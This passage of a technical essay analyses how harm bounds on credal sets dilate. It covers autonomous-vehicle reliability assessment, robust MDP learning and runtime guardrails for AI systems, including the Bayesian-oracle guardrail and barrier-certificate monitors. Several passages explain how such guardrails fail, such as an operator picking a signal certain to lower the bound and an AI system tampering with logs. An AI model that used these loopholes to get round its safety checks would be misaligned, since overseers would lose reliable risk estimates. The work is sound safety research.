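Under every member of the set, a failure therefore never makes the next failure less probable, nor does a success make it more probable. So a success cannot raise the harm bound, and a trial cannot strictly dilate the interval for the next failure.

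Wasserman and Seidenfeld study a related question, the probability that $\theta$ itself lies in a given range. They fix the prior probability of each range and allow any distribution within it. With ten equal ranges of probability 0.1 each, a single trial dilates the probabilities of only the two middle ranges. For example, the probability that $\theta$ is between 0.4 and 0.5 becomes 0.074–0.109 after a failure and 0.093–0.130 after a success. The probability that $\theta$ is below 0.1 cannot dilate, because a success is more likely at every rate in that range than at any rate outside it. With a hundred ranges, still only the middle two probabilities dilate, and those two ranges cover a fiftieth of the possible rates. Wasserman and Seidenfeld suggest that ordinary statistical data mitigates dilation, but they leave open how often it still occurs.

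### Conflict between prior and data

A fixed strength has a drawback when the analyst starts with real information. Suppose experience with similar systems puts the mean failure rate between 0.001 and 0.002, with a strength of 1,000. If 10 of the next 100 trials fail, the interval becomes 0.0100–0.0109. The interval would have been just as wide after no failures, even though 10 failures discredit the prior information. Its upper end is only about a ninth of the observed failure rate of 0.1.

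Walter and Augustin, in *Imprecision and prior-data conflict in generalized Bayesian inference*, use the width of the interval to register such conflicts. One way to do this is to let the strength vary as well as the mean. Members with low strength then move quickly towards the data while members with high strength stay close to the prior. With strengths from 10 to 1,000, the example gives these results:

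| Failures in 100 trials | Strength fixed at 1,000 | Strength from 10 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0009–0.0018 | 0.00009–0.0018 |
| 1 | 0.0018–0.0027 | 0.0018–0.0093 |
| 10 | 0.0100–0.0109 | 0.010–0.091 |

The prior interval is 0.001 wide, and with variable strength it widens whatever the number of failures. This is still not dilation, because the new interval never contains the old one. After no failures the upper end is below 0.002, and after one or more failures the lower end is above 0.001. A test with no failures also lowers the harm bound slightly, even though it widens the interval.

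A system with a failure rate of 0.0015 will usually pass 100 trials, but a clean test still counts as a conflict because the observed frequency in 100 trials can only be 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, and none of these lies between 0.001 and 0.002. With 1,000 trials and one failure, the frequency is 0.001 and the interval narrows to 0.0010–0.0015. The widening also fades as data accumulates. After 10,000 trials with 100 failures, a frequency five times the prior's upper bound, the interval is 0.0092–0.0100.

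Walter, Augustin and Coolen (2011) argue in *On Prior-Data Conflict in Predictive Bernoulli Inferences* that an inference should be less precise when data strongly conflict with prior knowledge than when they agree. Walter and Coolen (2016) propose in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement* prior sets that also become more precise when the agreement is especially strong. On this view, a wider interval is a useful warning that somebody should re-examine the prior information. The widening caused by an untested alarm gives no such warning, because the interval widens in the same way whatever the alarm shows.

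### Dilation that grows with the data

More data does not always remove dilation. Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman showed in 1997 that some robust Bayesian models dilate in the long run, and studied the rate at which this happens. An interval estimate for a failure rate illustrates the effect.

Suppose an engineer uses a method whose intervals contain the true failure rate 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. Before the test, every prior then gives probability 0.95 to the event that the interval will contain the true rate. Now let the credal set contain every mixture of a uniform prior, with weight 0.99, and an arbitrary prior, with weight 0.01. Once the engineer has seen the data, the worst arbitrary prior is one that puts all its weight just outside the interval. If 1% of the trials fail, the lower probability that the interval contains the true rate is approximately:

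| Trials | Lower probability |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.13 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.016 |

The upper probability approaches 1, since the arbitrary prior could instead put its weight inside the interval. The lower probability falls because the uniform prior spreads its weight over all rates, so the share near the observed frequency shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the interval gets shorter. The arbitrary prior's share does not shrink, because that prior can put all its weight on one rate.

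The engineer can prevent this with a longer interval. An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. With a million trials, the interval has to extend about 3.7 standard errors to keep its lower probability at 0.95. In general, its length has to shrink in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n / n}$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the engineer still learns the failure rate, but a little more slowly.

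Other neighbourhoods of the uniform prior give different results. With a total variation neighbourhood of size 0.01, the lower probability reaches 0 after roughly 1,500 trials, because the uniform prior probability of the short interval is then below 0.01 and some prior in the set gives that interval probability 0. With a density-ratio neighbourhood of factor 1.1, the lower probability never falls below about 0.945.

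The effect is much worse if the analyst contaminates the joint distribution of everything observed, not just the prior for the failure rate. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, and the base distribution gives harm a probability of 0.01, independent of ten fair coin flips. The upper bound on the probability of harm starts at 0.011. Any particular sequence of ten flips has a base probability of 1/1,024, about the same as one reading of the earlier thousand-position dial, so the bound rises to about 0.51 whatever the sequence. After 20 flips it would exceed 0.99. If the analyst trusts that the flips are fair and unrelated to harm, and contaminates only the probability of harm, the bound stays at 0.011. So an analyst who adds $\varepsilon$ as a precaution must also decide which part of the model to doubt. If the analyst doubts every part equally, irrelevant details in a log can eventually invalidate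 any certificate.

If a credal set is made from a short list of distributions that assign probability 0 to the same events, their forecasts of future observations almost certainly merge as the distributions are conditioned on the same growing record. The forecasts may still move further apart at first.

### Testing autonomous vehicles

Reliability researchers use credal sets in a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which helps them decide how much testing safety-critical software needs. An assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior that fits them, and reports the lowest posterior confidence that any of them gives. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to fatal accidents in autonomous vehicles and compares it with a widely cited RAND Corporation study that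 used classical statistics.

Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose the developers of a vehicle aimed for a rate a hundred times lower, and that the assessor is 90% confident before road testing that they achieved it. The assessor also assumes that no vehicle can have a rate below $10^{-15}$ per mile, since a tyre or an engine can always fail. Let $c$ be the prior confidence, $r_0$ the target rate and $r$ the rate that the assessor wants to rule out. After $n$ miles without a death, the lowest posterior confidence that the true rate is at most $r$ is

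$$\frac{c\,(1-r_0)^n}{c\,(1-r_0)^n + (1-c)(1-r)^n}.$$

The worst prior puts all its weight on two rates. One is the highest rate that still meets the target, which makes the clean record as improbable as possible for a vehicle that meets it. The other is just above $r$, which makes the clean record as probable as possible for a vehicle that isn't safe enough.

To reach 95% confidence that the vehicle is at least as safe as a human driver, the assessor needs 69 million miles without a death. With a prior confidence of only 10%, the assessor needs 476 million. The RAND method needs 275 million, but its 95% means something different, which is that a vehicle worse than a human driver would have a record this good at most 5% of the time. No amount of driving without a death can support a claim of a rate below the target, because the prior beliefs don't specify how far below the target the true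 rate might be.

In this model, miles without a death always lower the upper probability that the vehicle is worse than a human driver, so the bounds do not strictly dilate. But if a death occurred just after the first 69 million miles, that probability would jump from 0.05 to more than 0.99999. Under the worst prior, a vehicle that meets its target would then have a rate of $10^{-15}$, which makes a death almost incredible. Zhao and colleagues calculate that an assessor who has seen one death needs 3.88 billion miles in total to support a claim of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. The total depends heavily on the assumed lowest rate. If that rate were $10^{-20}$, the formula would require about 6.7 billion miles, and if it were 0, no distance would be enough.

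Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, obtain similar results for the probability that software will handle its next $m$ tasks without failing. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 successes in a row give a 99% probability of handling 46 more. They then keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, with boundaries at $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-4}$, and allow any distribution within each range. The number of successes required rises about tenfold, to 46,861. As the ranges become finer, the answer approaches the one for the full prior. With only two ranges, any failure reduces the worst-case probability of future success to 0, and no later record can raise it. An assessor can avoid this only with evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect.

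### Tests that raise the bound whatever they show

Conservative Bayesian inference can dilate when tests measure a different quantity from the one in the claim. Zhao and colleagues consider a new version of a vehicle, B, whose older version, A, has already been tested. The assessor is 90% confident that A meets its target and 80% confident that B is no worse than A. If A has driven 69 million miles without a death, B needs about 170 million death-free miles before the assessor can be 95% confident that it is as safe as a human driver. Beyond a certain point, more death-free miles for A increase the number that B needs.

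Even more strangely, the formulas imply that looking only at A's record over 10 billion miles dilates the interval for B, whether or not A has a death. Before any driving, the upper probability that B is worse than a human driver is 0.30, the sum of the 0.2 doubt about whether B is as good as A and the 0.1 doubt about A itself. If A drives the 10 billion miles without a death, the upper probability for B rises to 0.46. If A has one or more deaths, it rises above 0.999. The lower probability is 0 throughout.

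The worst prior is different in the two cases. After a clean record, it is one in which A is almost perfect wherever B is dangerous and only just meets its target wherever B is safe, so the clean record is evidence that B is dangerous. After a death, it is the reverse, with A almost perfect wherever B is safe. Neither prior has any engineering basis, but the stated beliefs don't exclude either. An assessor who knows that the two versions share most of their safety systems could rule out both by using that knowledge to narrow the credal set. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, A's clean miles count in full towards B's requirement.

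*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes another case of dilation, though without using the word. A monitor in a vehicle decides whether to intervene. It can fail by giving a false alarm or by missing a danger, but a log may record only that a failure occurred. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the monitor's failure rate is at most one in 10,000 decisions, and certain that it is at least one in a million. After 10,000 decisions with one failure of unknown type, the paper's formula gives an upper probability of about 0.005 that the true failure rate exceeds one in 1,000. If the assessor then learns which type of failure it was, the upper probability becomes 1 in either case, and no number of later successes will lower it.

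The prior beliefs limit only the total failure rate, so they allow for a reliable monitor that never gives false alarms or one that never misses a danger. Once the assessor knows which type of failure occurred, the worst prior is one under which a reliable monitor could not have failed in that way. No single prior can rule out both types, because even a reliable monitor sometimes fails.

Salako and Muhammad conclude that records without failure types can make an assessment dangerously optimistic. They recommend computing the worst confidence for each possible combination of types and using the lowest. This has the same effect as a rectangular set, since the assessor accepts the higher bound before learning the type. But given the stated beliefs, 0.005 is a correct upper bound for someone who doesn't know the type, so calling it optimistic requires further argument. Evidence that a reliable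 monitor can fail in either way would address the cause directly. If each type of failure has a positive minimum rate, confidence can recover, although sometimes very slowly. In one of their examples, recovering from a single failure after about 900 billion successes takes about 10 trillion more successes.

They also relax the assumption that trials are independent. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, worst-case confidence first rises during a long run without failures and then falls towards 0. Such a run may only mean that driving conditions stayed easy, and beyond some length this explanation determines the worst case. The guarantee that a success never raises the harm bound therefore holds only if the assessor is certain that every trial has the same failure rate.

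### Learning a model of the environment

A robot or control system may have thousands of unknown probabilities, one for each way it can move from one state to another. In *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022), Suilen, Parker and colleagues bound each probability with an interval and update the intervals as the system gathers experience. At any time, they can compute a policy with the best worst-case performance, along with the value of that performance. If the value isn't good enough, the system collects more data.

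Their update gives every interval a range of strengths, following Walter and Augustin. If the observed frequencies agree with the intervals, it uses the higher strength. If some frequency is above its interval, it uses the lower strength for the upper ends, and if some frequency is below its interval, it does the same for the lower ends. Suppose a robot can move forward, slip or stop, with current intervals of 0.5–0.95, 0.01–0.02 and 0.01–0.4, and strengths from 50 to 100. In 50 further attempts it moves forward 35 times, slips 10 times and stops 5 times. Only the frequency of slipping, 0.2, lies outside its interval. The new ends for slipping are

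$$\frac{100 \times 0.01 + 10}{150} \approx 0.073 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{50 \times 0.02 + 10}{100} = 0.11,$$

so the interval is almost four times as wide as before.

The rule as written does not widen intervals when there are only two possible next states and their intervals mirror each other, as the default starting intervals do. If slipping happens more often than its interval allows, not slipping must happen less often than its interval allows. Both ends then use the lower strength, and the interval narrows even though the data conflict with it.

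Suilen and colleagues started every uncertain transition at 0.0001–0.9999 with strengths from 5 to 10, and ran each experiment 100 times. The tasks included avoiding an aircraft collision and crossing a slippery grid with traps. Their method was the first to find the best policy in all six environments, ahead of a single-estimate method, a reinforcement learning algorithm and intervals with a statistical guarantee. Worst-case performance in the learned model was usually a safe underestimate of real performance. They also swapped the transition probabilities midway through some experiments. Of the methods tested there, only theirs found good policies both before and after the change. It adapted faster when they capped the strengths, which kept old data from outweighing new data indefinitely.

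The linearly updated intervals come with no guarantee of containing the true probabilities. The statistical alternative, which uses Hoeffding's inequality, has one. With $N$ samples and an allowed error probability $\gamma$, the true value lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\gamma)}{2N}}$$

of the observed frequency with probability at least $1 - \gamma$. But this holds for a sample size chosen in advance. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, point out that most earlier methods for learning such models recompute fixed-sample intervals until the result is precise enough, reusing the full error allowance each time. This is like repeating an experiment until it gives the desired answer. They show that with some intervals a data-dependent stopping rule can produce a final interval that is certain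 to miss the true value.

Their remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with the stated probability, all contain the true value, however long the series continues. An engineer can therefore check after every sample and stop at any time. Even with this stronger guarantee, their tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best, partly because it uses the connection between successive estimates. The bounds from the imprecise beta model depend on the prior set but not on the stopping rule. After 998 clean trials with $s = 2$, the harm bound is 0.002, even if the engineer stopped because the bound had reached that value.

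Other recent work uses the structure of the model to reduce the data needed. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) learns separate components of the transition probabilities and combines them, which takes fewer samples than learning every complete transition. It can bound worst-case performance with high confidence after any number of interactions. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) keeps the learned set non-rectangular, which gives much tighter estimates than separate intervals but makes the worst case hard to compute. It therefore offers a series of larger sets that are easier to solve. Each contains the original set, so the guarantee still holds, and an engineer can choose how much precision to give up for speed.

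## Harm bounds recomputed while an AI system runs

A guardrail for an AI system estimates the probability that each action the system proposes will cause harm, and blocks the action if the estimate is above a limit. It has to do this while the system runs, whereas a vehicle or a robot policy can be tested for months before anyone relies on a bound for it. The guardrail's estimate changes with every observation, so dilation could affect it at every step.

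Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail of this kind, which could serve as the verifier in a guaranteed-safe design. They start from a set of theories of the world, one of which is right, though nobody knows which. If the theories are equally plausible, the highest of their harm estimates must be at least as high as the correct one. The average could be too low, because the correct theory may be outnumbered by theories that give lower estimates. But if the set includes every theory that anyone could invent, every action will be unacceptably harmful according to at least one of them. The guardrail therefore has to drop theories that the data have made implausible.

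### How the guardrail computes its bound

The method needs a list of theories, which may be infinite if the theories can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each theory assigns a probability to every sequence of observations, and a probability of harm to every action the system might propose. Each theory also has a prior weight, which is updated by Bayes' rule after every observation.

The guardrail then sorts the theories from the highest posterior weight to the lowest. If $w_n$ is the weight of the theory in place $n$, it keeps that theory when

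$$w_n \ge \alpha\,(w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n),$$

where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Suppose four theories have weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The guardrail keeps the second theory, because 0.3 is more than 0.09, and drops the third, because 0.08 is less than 0.098. It drops the fourth too. The harm bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps, here the first two. A smaller $\alpha$ keeps more theories and makes the guardrail more cautious, but the set is always finite.

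The remaining theories act as a credal set. After every observation, the guardrail selects this set again from the full list of theories rather than updating it by the generalized Bayes rule, so a theory can drop out and later return.

### Why the bound holds at all times

Let $P(i^*)$ be the prior weight of the correct theory. Bengio and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the bound never falls below the true probability of harm for any proposed action. The observations needn't be independent, and their distribution may change as the system acts.

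The proof depends on how far the weight of the correct theory can fall. Write $w^*$ for its present weight, $P^*(z)$ for the probability it gives to the next observation $z$, and $w_j$ and $P_j(z)$ for the weight and prediction of theory $j$. If the correct theory generates the observations, the expected value of 1 divided by its next weight is

$$\sum_z P^*(z)\,\frac{\sum_j w_j P_j(z)}{w^* P^*(z)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{w^*}.$$

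The factor $P^*(z)$ cancels, and what remains in the numerator adds up to at most 1, so the reciprocal of the weight cannot rise on average. Ville's inequality (1939) limits the chance that such a quantity ever grows by a given factor. In a fair casino, for example, the chance of ever turning \$1 into \$20 is at most one in twenty. Likewise, the chance that the correct theory's weight ever falls below $\delta$ times its prior weight is at most $\delta$. If its prior weight is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.05, its weight stays at or above 0.005 forever with probability at least 0.95. The guardrail keeps every theory whose weight is at least $\alpha$, so if $\alpha$ is below 0.005, it always keeps the correct one with at least that probability.

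The limit on the weight can't be improved in general. Suppose the correct theory gives the first observation a probability of 0.05, a rival gives it a probability of 1, and both give the same probabilities to everything afterwards. If that observation occurs, the correct theory loses most of its weight relative to the rival and never recovers it.

Bengio and colleagues also consider independent observations from one fixed distribution. The correct theory's weight then approaches 1, and a simpler method works in the long run. It finds the theory with the highest product of weight and harm probability, and uses that theory's harm probability as the bound. But the theorem doesn't give the number of observations this takes, so an operator can't tell whether the bound is valid yet.

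Both results require the correct theory to be on the list with a positive prior weight. Bengio and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose a coin is fair, but the list has only two theories, one giving heads a 60% chance and the other 40%. Each theory's posterior weight then comes close to 0 and close to 1 infinitely often. If one theory predicted harm and the other didn't, the average estimate of harm would keep swinging between their predictions forever.

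Another problem is that the log may not match the harm that actually occurs. One theory may predict the harm itself, while another predicts what the log will show. As long as the log is accurate, no data can distinguish the two. With a small enough $\alpha$, the guardrail is likely to keep both. If the correct theory counts tampering with the log as harm, the guardrail could then block the first attempt to tamper.

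### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated agent that repeatedly chooses among ten actions, a set-up called a bandit. Each action has ten visible yes-or-no features. Only some features earn a reward, and the agent isn't told which. The reward for an action varies around an average equal to the number of rewarded features it has. The agent starts with equal weight on all 1,024 possible lists of rewarded features and learns from the rewards it receives. It tends to choose actions with a high expected reward but sometimes tries others.

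If a reward exceeds a fixed threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the best action's average reward, so the actions with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous. Without an explosion, an episode lasts 25 steps unless the guardrail rejects all ten actions. The paper reports averages over 10,000 episodes for several values of $\alpha$ and several limits on the probability of harm.

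With $\alpha$ near 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that averages the theories' harm estimates by weight. Riskier settings earned more reward up to a point, but with a limit of 0.1, some led to so many early explosions that the reward began to fall. Even a guardrail given the correct theory allowed many explosions at that limit, because 25 actions that each have a 0.1 probability of harm will cause an explosion 93% of the time.

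The theorem guarantees little at the settings that produced a useful reward. Every theory starts with a weight of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ below 0.00005. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the rule initially keeps only ten of the 1,024 theories, and the way the program breaks ties determines which ten.

The bound was at least as high as the true probability of harm more often than the theorem guarantees. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, however, a large $\alpha$ usually gave a bound that was too low. The good overall record came from less dangerous actions. Auditors of such a guardrail should therefore count its failures on dangerous actions separately.

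### A bound that is certain to rise

Even with the guarantee, the bound can rise no matter what the system observes. In an example that is not from the paper, theories 1, 2 and 3 have weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and they put the probability that an action causes harm at 0.001, 0.5 and 0.5. Let $\alpha$ be 0.15. The system is about to receive a signal of 1 or 0. Theory 1 gives the two values equal probability, theory 2 predicts 1 and theory 3 predicts 0.

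| | Weight of theory 1 | Weight of theory 2 | Weight of theory 3 | Harm bound | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signal | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1008 |
| After a 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1008 |
| After a 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1008 |

Before the signal, the guardrail keeps only theory 1, since 0.1 is less than 0.15 × 0.9. Either signal eliminates one harmful theory and doubles the weight of the other to 0.2, which is enough for the guardrail to keep it. The bound then rises from 0.001 to 0.5. The weighted average of the harm estimates stays the same, because the total weight of the harmful theories is 0.2 throughout.

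This doesn't violate the guarantee, which is only that the bound won't be too low. If theory 1 is correct, the bound is exactly right before the signal and much too high afterwards. The guarantee covers theory 1 for any $\delta$ above 0.15/0.8, or 0.1875. It would cover theory 2 or 3 only if $\delta$ were above 1.5, which is impossible for a probability. So if either of those theories is correct, the first bound is 500 times too low, but this doesn't contradict the theorem.

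A smaller $\alpha$ doesn't rule out such jumps. Suppose the three theories start with equal weights and $\alpha$ is 0.015, so that a 95% guarantee covers all of them. Observations before the signal change the weights to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, so the guardrail keeps only theory 1. Either signal then doubles the weight of one harmful theory to 0.02, and the bound again jumps from 0.001 to 0.5.

The bound can also rise when no theory enters or leaves the set. Suppose two theories, each with weight 0.5, represent the extreme cases of the untested alarm. In one, harm occurs only on days when the alarm sounds, and in the other, only on silent days. A reading leaves their weights unchanged, but the bound rises from 0.01 to 0.02 whether or not the alarm sounds, for any $\alpha$ up to 0.5.

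The bound can also be certain to fall, which the generalized Bayes rule does not allow when there are finitely many possible observations. Suppose $\alpha$ is again 0.15. A harmful theory has weight 0.12, one safe theory has 0.6, and four minor safe theories have 0.07 each. The guardrail keeps the harmful theory because 0.12 is more than 0.15 × 0.72, and the bound is 0.5. Two of the minor theories predict that a signal will be 1, the other two predict 0, and the remaining theories give each value probability 0.5. Either result raises two minor theories to 0.14, ahead of the harmful one. The harmful theory's weight is still 0.12, but the guardrail now drops it because 0.12 is less than 0.15 × 1. The bound falls to 0.001, even though the signal gave no information about harm.

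An operator who wanted a certificate could seek out a signal like this. A simpler rule would keep every theory whose weight is at least $\alpha$. This would close the loophole when each theory's harm probability is constant, because no theory's weight can be certain to fall. The proof of the guarantee also works for this rule.

### When the lowest bound so far still holds

After a bound rises, the earlier, lower one can still be used if all the bounds hold at once. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, construct sequences of intervals that meet this condition however long testing continues. The added width is fairly modest, with one version staying within twice the width of an ordinary interval over five orders of magnitude of sample size.

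Suppose a system has a constant failure rate, and such a method gives upper bounds of 0.030, 0.012 and 0.014 after three rounds of testing. If all three bounds hold, the lowest must hold too, so the engineer can keep 0.012. The same reasoning applies to the guardrail when the true probability of harm is constant. In the example with three theories, the signal doesn't change the probability of harm under any theory, so the operator could keep the bound of 0.001 with the same guarantee.

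That guarantee allows for some failures, however, and later evidence may show that one has occurred. In the version with equal starting weights, if harm follows the first action after the signal, the weight of the surviving harmful theory rises from 0.02 to about 0.91. An operator who still used 0.001 would be relying on a 95% guarantee in what is probably one of the other 5% of cases. With two-sided intervals, the warning can be more obvious, because the intervals may no longer have any value in common. Howard and colleagues say this probably means that the quantity is drifting, in which case it makes more sense to use only the latest interval.

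The untested alarm is different because the probability of harm itself depends on the reading. The bound of 0.01 still holds for all days taken together, but it may not hold for days when the alarm sounds. A guarantee that covers all times covers both figures, but the operator still can't use one in place of the other.

Drift causes the same difficulty. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) shows that when the mean changes from day to day, an earlier result still constrains the means of the days it covered, but not those of later days.

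Some methods avoid the problem by bounding an average over time, but an operator may need to know the current risk. The bounds in *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) cover the running average of the means. If a machine has a daily harm probability of 0.001 for 900 days and 0.02 for the next 100, the running average is 0.0029. A valid upper bound on that average could be far below the current daily probability of 0.02.

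### Bounds that cannot be certain to rise

A bound that already takes later observations into account can avoid these jumps. Rectangular credal sets have this property, and so do barrier certificates, which engineers use for systems with random disturbances. A barrier certificate is a function $B$ that is at least 0 at every state of the system and at least 1 at every unsafe state. If the expected value of $B$ after the next step is never higher than its present value, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from state $x$ is at most $B(x)$.

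$B$ is a harm bound that changes as the system moves. It may rise after some steps, but it can't be certain to rise, because its expected value can't increase. If $B$ is 0.01 at the start, that bound already accounts for everything the system might encounter later.

Engineers often train $B$ on data, which makes it hard to know whether the condition on $B$ holds. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that tests the condition while the system runs. The test works like a series of bets that $B$ will rise. At each step, the monitor multiplies a stake by $1 + \lambda d$, where $d$ is the change in $B$ and the monitor sets $\lambda$ before measuring $d$. If the condition holds, the stake can't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, it then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, so the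 monitor raises an alarm when it does. With $\lambda$ at 20 and $B$ rising by 0.01 per step, the alarm comes after 17 steps.

The alarm is evidence that the certificate is wrong, not a prediction that the system is about to become unsafe. The limit on false alarms applies to each run separately, so a thousand runs with a valid certificate could produce about 50 false alarms. In a trial with a robot policy that acts on images and instructions, Cao and colleagues combined the monitors with an intervention chosen in advance. The combination reduced the number of unsafe runs and took an average of 0.43 milliseconds per step.

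Averaging over theories also avoids a guaranteed rise, as the constant 0.1008 in the table shows. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses a single posterior in a later guardrail. The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the odds) by at least a set amount, compared with withholding it. The drawback is that the system is safe only relative to the posterior, so the guardrail won't detect a hazard that the data don't reveal. The paper also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and says that a system for which withholding answers is risky needs a separate analysis.

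A good limit on each answer doesn't by itself limit the risk of a whole deployment. Suppose the guardrail lets each answer raise the log-odds of harm by just under 0.1, which multiplies the odds by about 1.1. If the increases add up over 100 answers, they multiply the odds by about 22,000, and a probability of 0.0001 becomes roughly 0.69. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues therefore distinguish the limit on one answer from the limit on the deployment, and suggest that a designer could divide a total risk budget among the answers. The designer would first have to show how the increases combine.

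### Theories that describe only part of the world

The 2024 guarantee requires a theory that correctly describes everything the system will observe. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) call this implausible for a system in the open world, because the world contains the system itself and others at least as complex. Several researchers are working on theories that leave some things unspecified.

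In *Partial Bayesian Models for Guaranteed Safe AI*, Burgess and Cohen let a theory predict only when it is active. A weather theory, for instance, is active only when the next observation concerns the weather. They report that if the list of theories contains an accurate partial theory, predictions become accurate while that theory is active, and a harm bound also holds at those times with probability $1 - \delta$. Engineers could then check each theory separately and reuse it in other systems. But the bound does not apply at other times, so an operator needs to know when a relevant theory is active.

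A theory can also be a credal set. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes models that recommend one action in each state, predict the results of that action only, and allow any result for the others. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), the learner must find out which credal set describes its environment, and it aims to do about as well as the best worst-case result that set allows. It can learn which set is correct without ever learning a single distribution. Aryal and colleagues built a small agent that combines such sets with the infra-Bayesian update. In an environment that was partly open in this way, it lost less reward in the worst case than standard learning agents. Their program handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state, so it is far from a guardrail for a deployed system.

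Designers can also infer a credal set from data. *Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) does this with several training sets from different sources. One of its methods takes the highest probability that any source gives each outcome, then divides these figures by the largest of them. In an example with three outcomes, the highest figures are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6, so the upper probabilities become 0.5, 1 and 0.75. If the first outcome were harm, its upper bound would be 0.5, which is higher than the probability from any source. The resulting guarantees still assume that new data come from a distribution in the set.

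A partial theory may leave out what matters for safety. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that two histories can lead to the same predicted reward but differ in information needed to choose a safe action. A model that learned only to predict reward could treat them as the same.

### Writing a certificate that someone can renew

An operator who plans to recompute a certificate should write down the possible observations and the updating rule before collecting any data. Otherwise they can choose a signal that is certain to lower the bound, or switch rules after an unwelcome result. They also have to describe how reports are generated, because a diagnostic that always checks the same component justifies a different conclusion from one that selects which component to name.

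The certificate also has to state whether its bound applies to a policy or to a single day given the alarm's reading. For the untested alarm, the probability of harm is at most 0.01 if we run the machine every day, whatever the alarm shows, and at most 0.02 on any given day once we know the reading. An organization with a threshold of 0.015 can therefore certify the policy but not each day given its reading.

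If the certificate has to remain valid after each reading, the analyst should calculate the bound that would follow each observation on the list and certify the highest. This is 0.02 for the untested alarm and 0.5 for the guardrail with three theories. A certificate based on 0.001 would have become invalid at the next signal.

*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) describes a programming language that can help with this calculation. A programmer can give a probability as an interval, such as 0.6 to 0.9 for a robot's chance of completing a move. With two such intervals, the program computes the results for all four combinations of their endpoints. It can also search for the worst case by gradually adjusting the unknown probabilities, which is more practical when there are many of them. But the search may stop before it finds the worst case, so a certificate would need a separate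 proof that no combination is worse.

When the worst later bound is too high, an experiment on how the alarm relates to harm may lower it. The certificate with a threshold of 0.015 remains valid after either reading of the untested alarm if the share of harmful days with an alarm is between 25% and 75%. More days of ordinary alarm records wouldn't reveal that share, but engineers could recreate accidents in a simulator and count how often the alarm sounds. If it sounds in 15 of 30 simulated accidents, Hoeffding's inequality puts the share between 0.252 and 0.748 with 95% confidence. The interval for the probability of harm then still dilates, but its upper bound stays just below 0.015 after either reading. This result depends on whether the simulated accidents resemble real ones, and the certificate should mention the 5% chance that the interval for the share is wrong.

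An alarm that sounds in 27 of the 30 accidents would be more useful, even though the certificate would fail whenever the alarm sounded. The same inequality gives a share of at least 0.65, so the harm bound after silence would be at most 0.007. The operator could run the machine only on days when the alarm stayed silent.

Each renewal of a bound also adds a chance of error. If an analyst issues a fresh 95% bound every month, the chance that at least one is wrong over a year could be as high as 60%. Giving each month's bound an error probability of 0.05/12 keeps that chance to at most 5%. If the system doesn't change, a confidence sequence gives the same guarantee without a fixed schedule. A new version of the system needs new data and its own share of the 5%.

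The choice of method can determine whether a certificate is feasible. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) suggests using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many tests a certificate needs, and gives the example of a failure probability of one in a billion with 99% confidence. If no test fails, the inequality still requires about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ tests, while an exact calculation requires about 4.6 billion.

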